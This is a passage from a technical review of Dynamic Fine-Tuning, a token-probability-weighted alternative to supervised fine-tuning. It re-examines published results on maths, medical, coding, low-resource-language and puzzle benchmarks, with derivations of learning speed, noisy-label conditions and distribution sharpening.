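| DeepSeekMath-7B, NuminaMath | 14.81 | 18.15 | 3.34 |
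| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 30.28 | 31.58 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 39.60 | 37.15 | −2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its own correct answers | 31.86 | 35.43 | 3.57 |

DFT was behind iw-SFT only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and all of iw-SFT's lead there comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the two smallest tests. On AIME 2024, iw-SFT scored 16.46 and DFT scored 8.56, which is 79 correct answers against 41. DFT was 4.5 points ahead on Minerva Math.

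The filtered answers helped DFT more than iw-SFT. Using them instead of NuminaMath solutions raised iw-SFT's average by 1.6 points and DFT's by 3.9, or by 4.8 measured from the lower of DFT's two scores, as Wu and colleagues do. The comparisons between the two methods also involve more than a change in weights, because Wu and colleagues trained iw-SFT with the settings from its original paper, except that they limited it to one pass over the data.

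The version of iw-SFT in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) weights each token separately, by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the reference model, and limits the ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8. This may explain why iw-SFT succeeded on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where other whole-answer weights had failed.

If the reference is the starting model, every weight starts at 1, as in SFT. A token's weight then rises or falls as training makes the token more or less likely. If Wu and colleagues also used a token version, iw-SFT could shift emphasis within an answer, as DFT does, but it would not start by giving unlikely tokens less weight.

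### Sampling from the model without a checker

Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Token Rollout*, tested a way to train on the model's own samples with little extra compute when only example answers are available. DFT is equivalent to rewarding the model for single tokens that match the example, and their method actually samples tokens. At each position, it draws 256 tokens from the model at temperature 1.3 and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the example and −0.1 if it doesn't. Because the model doesn't have to generate full answers, training Qwen2.5-7B took 2 hours 7 minutes, one minute longer than SFT.

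One of the variants Ming and colleagues tested comes close to DFT, though they did not run DFT itself. When a sampled token that doesn't match the example token gets a reward of 0, the example token's loss is weighted by the share of draws that match it, which approximates the model's probability p for that token. The approximation is loose for unlikely tokens. Sampling at temperature 1.3 makes most of them appear more often than p implies, but those that never appear in 256 draws get no weight.

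The comparison used 5,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and tested the models at temperature 0.7. The scores are averages over seven maths tests.

| Model | SFT | Miss earns 0 | Miss earns −0.1 | Miss earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.52 | 35.31 | 35.76 | 35.06 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.98 | 45.58 | 45.61 | 46.48 |

The gain on Qwen3-4B-Base is large partly because SFT lowered the model's score from its base of 39.14. In another experiment, Ming and colleagues trained on 50,000 NuminaMath examples with the DFT paper's learning rate and batch size. Their method, with a reward of −0.1 for a miss, beat SFT by 2.4 points on each model, again at temperature 0.7.

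They argue that penalising wrong tokens is crucial and gives their method an advantage over DFT. Their maths results do not support this, since a reward of −0.1 for wrong tokens beat a reward of 0 in only 7 of the 14 pairings of model and test. On code and general reasoning, it did better in 8 of 10.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little difference. If the draws came from the model's unmodified distribution, the expected reward would be

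$$p - 0.1\,(1-p) \;=\; 1.1\,p - 0.1$$

The gradient of the expected reward is 1.1∇p, the DFT gradient multiplied by a constant. Any real benefit from the penalty must therefore come from sampling noise or from the higher sampling temperature of 1.3. At that temperature, unlikely tokens appear more often than the model would normally produce them, so penalising misses lowers their probability and sharpens the distribution slightly. Rewarding misses should do the opposite, and training did become unstable when Ming and colleagues set that reward to +0.1.

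The same calculation weakens their claim that the results show that training on a model's own samples matters. DFT gets nearly the same average update from fixed text, without sampling. Like DFT, their method gives the model no practice at continuing from its own text.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, provide that practice without a reward function. Their method uses one model as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question and writes a full answer. The teacher also receives an example answer, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the student's own text.

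This works only if the model can make good use of an example in its prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded on 42% of requests without an example and on all of them when shown an example answer to the same request. Shenfeld and colleagues report higher accuracy on new tasks and less loss of existing abilities than with SFT, but their method requires generating answers throughout training, which DFT on fixed examples does not.

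## Dependence on what the model already knows

Wu and colleagues report that their method failed when they fine-tuned a model on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions from real users with answers in Wikipedia. The model's accuracy was 31.24% before fine-tuning, 36.62% after SFT and 30.14% after DFT. They explain that DFT weights the data by the model's own confidence, so it reinforces what the model already predicts and can hinder learning when the model lacks the facts. They recommend SFT for teaching new facts.

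### How long an unlikely token takes to learn

A simple case gives exact figures for DFT's slow start on unlikely tokens. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and training changes only the logit z of the correct one, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let t be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, with steps small enough to treat as continuous. The two losses then move the logit at these rates:

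$$\text{SFT:}\;\; \frac{dz}{dt} = 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{DFT:}\;\; \frac{dz}{dt} = p\,(1-p)$$

Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, the probability itself rises at a rate of $p(1-p)^2$ under SFT and $p^2(1-p)^2$ under DFT. Integrating the inverse of each rate gives the time needed to move from $p_0$ to $p_1$:

$$T_{\text{SFT}} = \left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{p_1} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{DFT}} = \left[2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p}\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}$$

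| Starting probability | Time to reach 0.9, SFT | Time to reach 0.9, DFT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 15.8 | 121 | 7.7 |
| 0.001 | 18.1 | 1,026 | 57 |
| 0.0001 | 20.4 | 10,031 | 491 |

Because of the 1/p term, DFT needs roughly ten times as long each time the starting probability falls by a factor of ten, while SFT needs only about 2.3 more units of time. In a run lasting 20 units, SFT would raise a token's probability from 0.001 to above 0.9, but DFT would raise it only to about 0.00102.

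In a real network, training on related examples can raise an unlikely token's probability, but other training data can also keep it low. If the rest of the training data pushes the token's logit down with a constant strength of 0.05, the token's probability still rises under SFT from any starting point until it reaches 0.95. Under DFT, it rises only if it starts above about 0.053. Otherwise it falls, which further weakens DFT's upward push on the token. This may explain how DFT can leave a model worse at factual questions than before training, and it fits the observation in *PriFT* that DFT suppresses poorly supported tokens more than SFT does.

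### From maths to invented puzzles

Li and colleagues tested how the best loss depends on the model prior, meaning how well the model already predicts the training answers. They used the generalised cross-entropy of Zhang and Sabuncu, $(1-p^{\alpha})/\alpha$, which approaches the SFT loss as α approaches 0 and has the same gradient as DFT at α = 1.

The push on the target token's logit is $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$, which is largest at p = α/(1 + α).

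| α | Push is largest at p = | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 1 (DFT) | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.91 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

Li and colleagues call a loss prior-leaning if it concentrates on likely tokens and prior-averse if it concentrates on unlikely ones. They claim that prior-leaning losses work best where the model's prior is strong and prior-averse losses work best where it is weak, and they call this the "model-capability continuum". They measure the prior by the mean of p over the training answers before fine-tuning. This mean was 0.76 to 0.81 on maths solutions, 0.50 to 0.59 on medical reasoning, and 0.01 to 0.07 on the letter puzzles.

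On maths, the −p loss beat SFT by 4 to 16 points, depending on the model. The medical experiments used about 23,000 worked answers for training and ten tests for evaluation. The averages below come from the individual scores, because the printed averages do not match them.

| Model | Mean p | Base | SFT | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 19.7 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 22.7 | 50.5 | 49.4 |
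| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 19.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 28.6 | 35.1 | 35.4 |

Li and colleagues describe the two losses as nearly indistinguishable here. That description fits the Qwen models, but for the LLaMA models it depends partly on the medical questions from GPQA. There seem to be only 78 of these questions, since every score is a multiple of 1/78. The −p loss scored 13 to 14 points higher than SFT on them, a difference of about ten questions. Without that test, SFT leads by 4.1 points on the smaller LLaMA model and 2.6 on the larger.

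Each puzzle shows a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, and the model has to name the word. Li and colleagues generated 40,000 puzzles for training and 20,000 for testing. They counted exact matches and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely its spelling resembled the correct one.

| Model | Exact match, SFT | Exact match, −p | Similarity, base | Similarity, SFT | Similarity, −p |
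|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.08 | 0.00 | 41.89 | 44.39 | 2.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.34 | 0.00 | 30.17 | 43.59 | 10.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 35.32 | 32.98 | 8.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.20 | 0.00 | 44.92 | 82.48 | 10.15 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B really learned the task, and only with SFT. It also had by far the highest mean p, at 0.07. The other three models mostly failed with either loss, so the contrast of 35.20 against 0.00 comes from one model. But −p damaged all four models, whose answers ended up much further from the right spelling than before training. Two of them have the same similarity score, 10.15, as they would if both gave the same fixed answer to every puzzle. DFT's optimum is to put all probability on the most common continuation, so a model that can't use the information in the puzzle could well end up doing that.

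Overfitting cannot explain this failure. Li and colleagues also measured mean p on the training answers after fine-tuning, and on the puzzles SFT raised it more than −p did, even though the −p loss directly maximises it. This is presumably because low initial probabilities made DFT's early updates too small to raise p much. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, report a related problem in ordinary classification, where existing losses in this family tend to underfit complex datasets.

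Li and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 10 and found opposite trends on maths and the puzzles. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths accuracy rose until α was about 1 and then stayed level. With Qwen2.5-7B, puzzle performance was best at 0.1, the lowest value tested, and fell quickly as α approached 1. At α = 0.1, a token with probability 0.01 still keeps 63% of its SFT gradient, so puzzle results worsened with anything stronger than mild down-weighting of unlikely tokens.

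The continuum may look steeper than it is because Li and colleagues tested maths at temperature 1.0 and the other two subjects at temperature 0, where the model always outputs its most likely token. Much of DFT's lead in maths may come from sharpening the distribution, which does not help at temperature 0. The test settings could therefore explain part of the gap between the maths and medical results, but not the collapse on the puzzles.

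### Training on only some of the tokens

Li and colleagues trained on only part of the maths tokens and found that the lowest-ranked tenth caused most of SFT's shortfall. They ranked the tokens before training, so the selected set stayed the same as the model changed. Besides SFT and −p, they tried a third loss, log(1 − p), whose gradient with respect to the target logit has magnitude p.

This third loss and −p both beat SFT when training included every token. When Li and colleagues trained on only the unlikely tokens, performance dropped sharply whichever loss they used. They conclude that unlikely tokens act mainly as noise for a strong model.

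*ProFit* (2026) reports a similar experiment with fixed probability thresholds. Training only on tokens above the threshold beat training on all tokens at every setting, while training only on tokens below it was unstable and severely reduced performance. However, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that depends more on knowledge, the advantage shrank slightly as the threshold rose. *ProFit* suggests this happened because the names of rare entities fell below the threshold.

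Training on unlikely tokens alone failed, but this is weak evidence that those tokens are noise. Such a dataset contains only positions where the target was not the model's top choice, or was only narrowly so. A model trained on nothing else would learn to lower the probability of its usual choices everywhere, including where they are right. Removing the least likely tenth of tokens raised accuracy, which is better evidence because the rest of the training stayed intact. But it shows only that those tokens did not help on these maths tests, for a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics.

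### Model size, code and poorly covered languages

If DFT depends on what the model already knows, its advantage should grow with model size. Its lead on maths did widen with each larger Qwen2.5 model, and Li and colleagues found the same trend in general instruction-following. They trained three models on about 140,000 examples and tested them with AlpacaEval2, in which a judge model compares two responses to the same prompt. After a correction for response length, the −p model won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion.

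They describe this as a test that changes only the size of the base model, but the learning rate also fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and then 10⁻⁶, and the batch size from 8 to 4 to 2. Lowering the learning rate changes how much a model can learn from each loss in one pass, and the effect may differ for a loss with smaller gradients. The trend is suggestive, but model size may not be its only cause.

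DFT improved coding results for one model but not for another. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had already trained heavily on code, −p finished about 3 points ahead of SFT. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, an older and more general model, on 10,000 coding examples. SFT raised its average from 20.3 to 26.4, while DFT lowered it slightly to 19.8. The training sets also differed, but the results fit the continuum.

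Languages with little text online are a more practical example of a weak prior than letter puzzles. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 95,000 examples in Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, then tested general knowledge and reasoning in each language. SFT beat −p in all 14 pairings of model and language. The LLaMA model's average score rose from 7.1 to 16.1 with SFT and to 11.5 with −p. The Qwen model's rose from 7.7 to 16.2 with SFT and to 13.3 with −p.

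There was no collapse this time, although −p left the LLaMA model worse than its base in Telugu and the Qwen model slightly worse than its base in Zulu. Most questions on this test offer ten options, so guessing would get about 10%. Both base models scored below that, so much of the improvement under either loss may have come from learning to give a valid answer at all.

### What the gradient-flow theorem requires

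Li and colleagues support the continuum with a theorem about gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. They measure success by how quickly each loss raises the model's chance of sampling the true next token at the start of training. They prove that −p raises this chance at least as fast as SFT when the model is strong, and no faster than SFT when the model is weak.

The weak case assumes that the model gives every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability, 1/V. DFT's first update is then SFT's update divided by V. SFT learns faster as long as the training labels are better than random, but at this first step the two methods differ only in learning rate.

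In the strong case, the probabilities of the true token and the training token must add up to at least 0.55 at least 70% of the time. The proof also assumes that only one next token is ever correct, that training can move all the logits equally easily, and that enough training labels are wrong. The last assumption matters most, as a short calculation from their proof shows. Write $\mathbf{p}$ for the vector of the model's probabilities, y for the true token, ỹ for the training token, and $e_y$ for the vector with a 1 at y and 0 elsewhere. The chance of sampling the true token initially rises at the rate

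$$w\;p_y\,\big\langle e_y - \mathbf{p},\; e_{\tilde y} - \mathbf{p} \big\rangle, \qquad w = 1 \text{ for SFT},\quad w = p_{\tilde y} \text{ for DFT}$$

When the label is correct, the two vectors are the same and their product is positive. SFT is then always faster, because DFT multiplies the same progress by a number below 1. Any advantage of DFT must come from wrong labels, where the product is usually negative and SFT does more harm.

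Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first token is correct, and every wrong label is the third token.

| Training label | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.156 | +0.094 |
| Wrong | −0.144 | −0.014 |

DFT makes faster progress on average only if more than about 32% of the labels are wrong. That is a high error rate for a worked solution, unless every acceptable alternative wording counts as an error, as it does under the assumption of a single correct token. The comparison also uses the same learning rate for both losses. Doubling DFT's learning rate in this example would make it progress faster even with no wrong labels, so the theorem is of little use for comparing two losses tuned separately.

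The full theorem also does not cover SFT and −p, the pair Li and colleagues use to illustrate it. It requires the difference between the two weights, here 1 − p, to stay below some number c when p is under 0.55 and above some number d when p is between 0.55 and 0.95, with c less than 10d. But 1 − p approaches 1 as p approaches 0, so c must be at least 1. It falls to 0.05 as p reaches 0.95, so d can be at most 0.05, which makes 10d at most 0.5. The conclusion can still hold for this pair with enough noise, as it does in the example.

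Their experiment on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fits the calculation well. They trained two models for one pass on about 5,000 questions, first with the original labels and then with some of the labels changed.

| Model | Base | SFT, clean labels | −p, clean labels | SFT, noisy labels | −p, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |
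| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |

Both models could already answer more than 80% of the questions, yet SFT still gave better results when the labels were clean. Li and colleagues place the clean version at the weak end of their continuum and the noisy version at the strong end, although the models and questions are the same, so position on the continuum depends on label quality as well as the model's capability.

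However, SFT's fall to 27% is surprisingly large, since guessing among the four options would score about 25%. If a small share of labels were changed at random, the correct option would still be the most common label, and a model that fitted the data well would still choose it. Li and colleagues call the noise small, so either it was systematic or something else went wrong in those runs.

### Medical questions, where more data reversed the order

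Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions with explanations. They chose an older model partly to avoid one that had already seen similar training data. Each run made three passes over the data. Scores are averages over three multiple-choice tests, and the base model scored 31.38.

| Training examples | Training steps, approximately | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
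| 10,000 | 470 | 33.37 | 29.19 |
| 30,000 | 1,400 | 36.02 | 33.14 |
| 100,000 | 4,700 | 35.71 | 38.06 |

DFT made the model worse with 10,000 examples but beat SFT by 2.35 points with 100,000. The reversal may be partly noise, because elsewhere in the paper DFT scores 25.97 instead of 29.19 in what appears to be the same 10,000-example setting, a difference larger than its lead with 100,000 examples.

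If the reversal is real, the slow start could plausibly explain it. In the two-token calculation, a token starting at probability 0.01 needs about eight times as long under DFT as under SFT, and the largest run had ten times as many steps as the smallest. The extra examples would help only with tokens and facts that recur in them, since a fact that appears in a single example is seen three times whatever the size of the dataset. Zhu and colleagues do not report a run of 30 passes over the same 10,000 examples, which would separate the effect of more steps from that of more varied data.

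SFT, meanwhile, stopped improving after 30,000 examples, perhaps because the model was learning things that do not raise test scores. Zhu and colleagues print a training example in which the answer to a question about the drug disulfiram is a long passage of textbook prose, including the misspelling "impoant", followed by the letter of the correct option. SFT trains the model strongly to reproduce the misspelling, while DFT gives little weight to it or to any drug names that the model rates as equally unlikely.

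*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports synthetic experiments in which DFT could beat SFT when the dataset was too small for its difficulty, because DFT overfitted less. On the small medical dataset, by contrast, DFT had not learned enough for overfitting to matter. Knowing the amount of data is therefore not enough to choose between DFT and SFT, because the amount affects both how much each loss overfits and whether DFT gets past its slow start.

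Results on larger models, all with 10,000 medical examples, are harder to fit to any simple story.

| Model | Base | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 53.30 | 41.56 | 42.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.27 | 60.02 | 45.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.50 | 68.14 | 55.99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.92 | 33.84 | 71.58 |

DFT finished below the base model every time. Qwen2.5-7B is a problem for the continuum because it already did well on these questions, yet DFT lowered its score by almost 20 points. The model may have been good at choosing the right option while still assigning low probability to the explanations in the training data. On Qwen2.5-72B, DFT did better than SFT only because it changed the scores less. SFT's fall of 39 points on that model looks more like a failed run than a property of the loss.

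### Noise or new information

These results suggest that an unlikely token may be noise, such as a typing error, an arbitrary choice of words or a mistaken step, for which DFT's lower weight is appropriate. But it may also be the new information that the example was meant to teach. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* points out that DFT suppresses both stylistic noise and dense biomedical content.

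The strongest support for the noise reading comes from maths, where dropping the bottom tenth of tokens removed most of SFT's disadvantage. Even there, "noise" is a loose word, because many of those tokens are probably correct and just differ from what the model would have written. Learning them does some harm and doesn't help on a test that checks only the final answer. The results for the languages and the clean version of OpenBookQA support the other reading. So do those for Natural Questions, because an answer there is often just a name or a date, with little surrounding text that could count as noise.

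If a model already predicts most of a solution well, a low-probability token is more often a quirk of the author than a gap in the model's knowledge. This is not guaranteed, because a model would also predict most tokens well in a text that states new facts in familiar prose, where the low-probability tokens may be the facts.

### Measuring mean p before choosing a loss

Li and colleagues suggest running the base model over the example answers before training and averaging the probabilities it gives the target tokens. This takes one forward pass over the data or a sample of it. If the mean is high, −p or SFT without the unlikely tokens is a natural candidate. If the predictions are close to uninformative, SFT is safer. Li and colleagues give no cut-off, and none of their three main settings has a mean between about 0.1 and 0.5 or between 0.6 and 0.75.

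A high mean probability can hide low probabilities on the tokens that matter. Take a 100-token answer in which 99 tokens have a mean probability of 0.81 and the last, a date the model has not learned, has a probability of 0.001. The mean is 0.80, the same as for maths solutions, so by this test DFT would be the better choice, even though it would barely train the model on the date. Mean p was also only loosely related to knowledge in Li and colleagues' medical results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the highest mean p of the four models on the medical answers, but after SFT it had the lowest test average, 15 points behind LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its high mean p may have come from predicting the style of a worked answer well, rather than from medical knowledge.

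Measuring p separately on the tokens that carry the answer would help with this. So would reading some of the least likely targets to see whether they are names and numbers or mostly turns of phrase.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that mean p is less reliable when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" at a probability of 0.95 and "Canberra" at 0.03. Mean p is still high because the model predicts the rest of the sentence easily, but DFT gives "Canberra" a push of only 0.03, compared with 0.97 under SFT. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls such cases "confident conflicts", where the target is unlikely and the model's distribution has low entropy, meaning that it concentrates on a few other tokens. Entropy can distinguish these cases from ones where the model spreads its probability over many tokens. But the paper identifies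 training on confident conflicts as the main cause of forgetting and reduces their weight, which protects what the model has right but also preserves its errors. A misspelling that the model correctly treats as unlikely can have the same probability and entropy as "Canberra", so telling them apart requires a source of facts outside the model.

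## Changes in the model during training

To see how DFT affects individual tokens, Wu and colleagues compared histograms of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of the training set, before training and after training with several methods. SFT shifted the whole distribution upwards, but most of the change came from unlikely tokens, and the number of tokens in the highest bin barely grew. After DFT, more tokens had probabilities close to 1 and more had probabilities close to 0. DPO, PPO and GRPO produced the same pattern as DFT, but much more weakly.

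The tokens in the lowest bin were mostly connectives and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model should not try to fit every token equally well. They compare this to teaching students the important concepts before polishing their use of connecting words.

That conclusion requires showing that commas and "the" are more common in the lowest bin than elsewhere, a comparison the paper doesn't report. These tokens are among the most common in any text, so they would be numerous in every bin. The histograms also have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which growth from 0.1% to 1% of tokens looks as large as growth from 10% to 100%.

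If connectives really are overrepresented, the reason may be that several tokens are often acceptable at the same point, rather than anything to do with grammar. For example, a solution can open with "Let", "Suppose" or "We", and a comma is often optional. DFT favors the most common continuation, which would leave the other acceptable ones with probabilities near 0. That alone would fill both ends of the histogram.

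The resemblance to reinforcement learning is also only weak evidence that DFT works in the same way. DPO, PPO and GRPO all have a term that directly lowers the probability of worse answers, and DFT does not. The milder changes under those three methods may also be due to smaller training steps, since their learning rate was a fiftieth of DFT's.

### How a target token can become less likely

A small DFT update on one target token alone cannot lower that token's probability, because the gradient always points towards raising it. The lowest-probability bin still grew, probably because updates on other tokens, which share the same parameters, lowered some tokens' probabilities. This explanation is an inference from the gradient, and the histograms do not test it.

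The simplest case is the earlier example in which 60% of answers begin with "The" and 40% with "It". Training on an answer that begins with "The" lowers the probability of "It". Under SFT, the model's probabilities settle at the frequencies in the data, but under DFT they do not, because each update is weighted by the model's probability p and then changes p.

Slowing this loop down makes it easier to follow. Suppose the weights stay fixed until training converges, and only then does the software recompute them. If token i has frequency $q_i$ in the data and a fixed weight $w_i$, the weighted loss is lowest at

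$$p_i = \frac{q_i\,w_i}{\sum_j q_j\,w_j}$$

The table starts from a model that already matches the data.

| Round | Weight on "The" | Weight on "It" | Resulting probability of "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

A single round of weighting makes only a modest difference, but DFT recomputes the weights at every step, which drives the probability of "The" towards 1. "It" becomes less likely even though every update on "It" raises its probability. This happens only if the data favour one token. If the answers were evenly split, the same formula would leave the model's probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

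DFT can also favor the wrong token for a long time when the starting probabilities are very unequal. Suppose 60% of solutions begin with "Let" and 40% with "We", but the model initially gives "Let" a probability of 0.001, "We" 0.099, and a word that never begins a solution 0.9. Suppose also that training changes the logits directly, in very small steps. When the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate reaches about 50, DFT has raised "We" to 0.95, and "Let" has fallen to about 0.0007. SFT would be close to the true frequencies by then. "Let" would eventually overtake "We" under DFT, but only after far more training.

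### Distance from the starting model

Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT keeps a model aligned with its pretraining distribution, but two other groups found the opposite on medical data. Zhu and colleagues tracked the KL divergence from the base model during training and found that DFT moved the model far away, while SFT kept it closer. *PriFT* reports that when LLaMA-2-7B was trained on 10,000 examples from MedMCQA, the divergence also rose quickly under DFT and stayed much lower under SFT.

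DFT can produce a large divergence even though it makes smaller updates to unlikely tokens, because KL divergence measured from the base model is especially sensitive to probabilities that fall towards zero. If a base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, sharpening these to 0.99 and 0.01 gives a divergence of 1.18, while reversing them to 0.4 and 0.6 gives only 0.08. At temperature 0, only the second change would alter the model's output. KL divergence therefore doesn't directly measure how much a model has forgotten.

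*PriFT* also compares each target token's probability before and during DFT, using the answers from 64 medical examples held out of training. The correlation between the two fell quickly to about 0.8, both for the probabilities and for their ranks, and the average absolute change rose to about 0.18. Most of this happened near the start of training, and the probabilities did not return to their original pattern.

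They then sorted the same tokens into five equal groups by their initial probability and followed the median of each group. The groups that started highest rose almost to 1, while the lowest fell towards 0. Random changes would tend to bring such groups closer together, so the widening gap is not an artifact of the sorting. SFT also separated the groups, but by less, and its correlations also fell less.

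The 64 examples were not in the training set, so DFT never computed a gradient on their tokens. Every change in those tokens' probabilities came through shared parameters, which supports the inference about the histograms. The measurement shows that the preferences the model learned in training carry over to new text, but it does not follow the feedback loop directly, because the loop concerns weights on training tokens.

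Much of the pattern could be sharpening. Lowering a base model's temperature would also push the probabilities of its most likely tokens towards 1 and those of the others towards 0, without changing its parameters. Comparing the DFT model with its base model at a lower temperature would show how much of the change goes beyond sharpening.

### Borrowing weights from a partly trained model

A further experiment in *PriFT* changes the token weights instead of only observing them. The researchers trained reference models with DFT on different numbers of examples and froze them. They then trained new models from the original checkpoint on a separate set of 10,000 medical examples, weighting each token's loss by its probability under one of the frozen references.

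The base model supplied the best weights. A reference trained on only 2,000 examples was substantially worse, and the new model's accuracy kept falling the longer the reference had trained, eventually below that of a model trained with ordinary DFT. References trained with SFT also deteriorated, but less.

The experiment shows that DFT's weights are not harmful merely because they keep changing, since the weights from the frozen DFT-trained reference never changed and were still worse. Ordinary DFT at least begins with the base model's probabilities, whereas a new model with a DFT-trained reference gets polarised weights from its first step. In a related test on maths, the researchers replaced the frozen reference with a slowly updated average of the model in training. Slower updates generally gave a higher Pass@16, but none beat the original base model.

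This is good evidence that DFT makes the model's probabilities less useful as weights, but weaker evidence that distance from the base model explains DFT's poor medical scores. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, DFT did badly with 10,000 medical examples but beat SFT with 100,000, even though a run ten times as long presumably did not end closer to the base model. They also added a KL penalty to SFT, which should have helped if drift itself were harmful, but average medical accuracy fell at all three dataset sizes.

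| Medical training examples | SFT | SFT with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 30.95 |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 31.33 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 31.85 |

A model has to move away from its starting point to learn, so the direction matters as well as the distance. The same penalty did help DFT, which suggests that DFT's movement was less useful than SFT's on these questions. But the penalty also adds a training signal at positions where DFT's own signal is almost zero, so reduced drift may not explain the improvement.

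### Sixteen attempts per problem

*PriFT* reports both Pass@16 and Avg@16 for seven models, which helps to show whether DFT mainly makes a model more reliable. All seven were trained on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions and tested on the usual five maths benchmarks at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Avg@16: base | SFT | DFT | Pass@16: base | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 | 8.77 | 18.48 | 19.31 | 35.90 | 44.33 |
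| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.50 | 9.08 | 18.96 | 49.56 | 39.49 | 43.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.10 | 17.84 | 31.41 | 57.25 | 50.28 | 54.23 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 16.17 | 12.82 | 20.57 | 47.45 | 42.99 | 45.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.95 | 23.54 | 35.89 | 64.12 | 55.52 | 53.86 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.87 | 23.22 | 36.36 | 66.40 | 55.03 | 57.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.47 | 22.44 | 32.54 | 57.96 | 55.80 | 54.32 |

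DFT's lead over SFT averages 10.9 points in Avg@16 but only 2.6 in Pass@16. After DFT, six of the seven models solved fewer problems within 16 attempts than their base versions did. The exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could hardly produce a correct answer before training. So on these tests, DFT mostly makes a model better at solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

Training reduced the number of different problems the model solved, most clearly on AIME 2024. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave about 42 correct answers out of 480, spread over 12 of the 30 problems. After DFT it gave about 38, but they covered only 4 problems. After SFT it also solved only 4 problems, with far fewer correct answers.

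The loss of variety is therefore not specific to DFT. *PriFT* describes methods of this kind as often improving Avg@16 at the expense of Pass@16. This is true relative to the base model, but DFT had a higher Pass@16 than SFT on five of the seven models. DFT was behind on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but there was no real difference, as three repeated runs averaged 55.0 for DFT and 55.3 for SFT, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

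The drop in performance from SFT on NuminaMath may hide part of DFT's effect. The downside of DFT's sharpening is easier to see when the training answers do less damage under SFT, as happened when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ScaleQuest-Math. Its solutions come from an earlier model in the same family and so should suit the model better. SFT reached a Pass@16 of 68.44, above the base model, while DFT reached 62.72. DFT still led in Avg@16, by 43.60 to 40.08.

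To check whether DFT's smaller updates matter, the researchers rescaled its weights to average 1, within each batch in one run and within each answer in another.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Avg@16 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.54 | 55.52 |
| DFT | 35.89 | 53.86 |
| DFT, rescaled within each batch | 35.77 | 57.81 |
| DFT, rescaled within each answer | 37.45 | 56.47 |

Smaller updates do not explain DFT's lead in Avg@16. DFT's Pass@16 rose by 3 to 4 points, enough to overtake SFT's, so small differences in Pass@16 are weak evidence.

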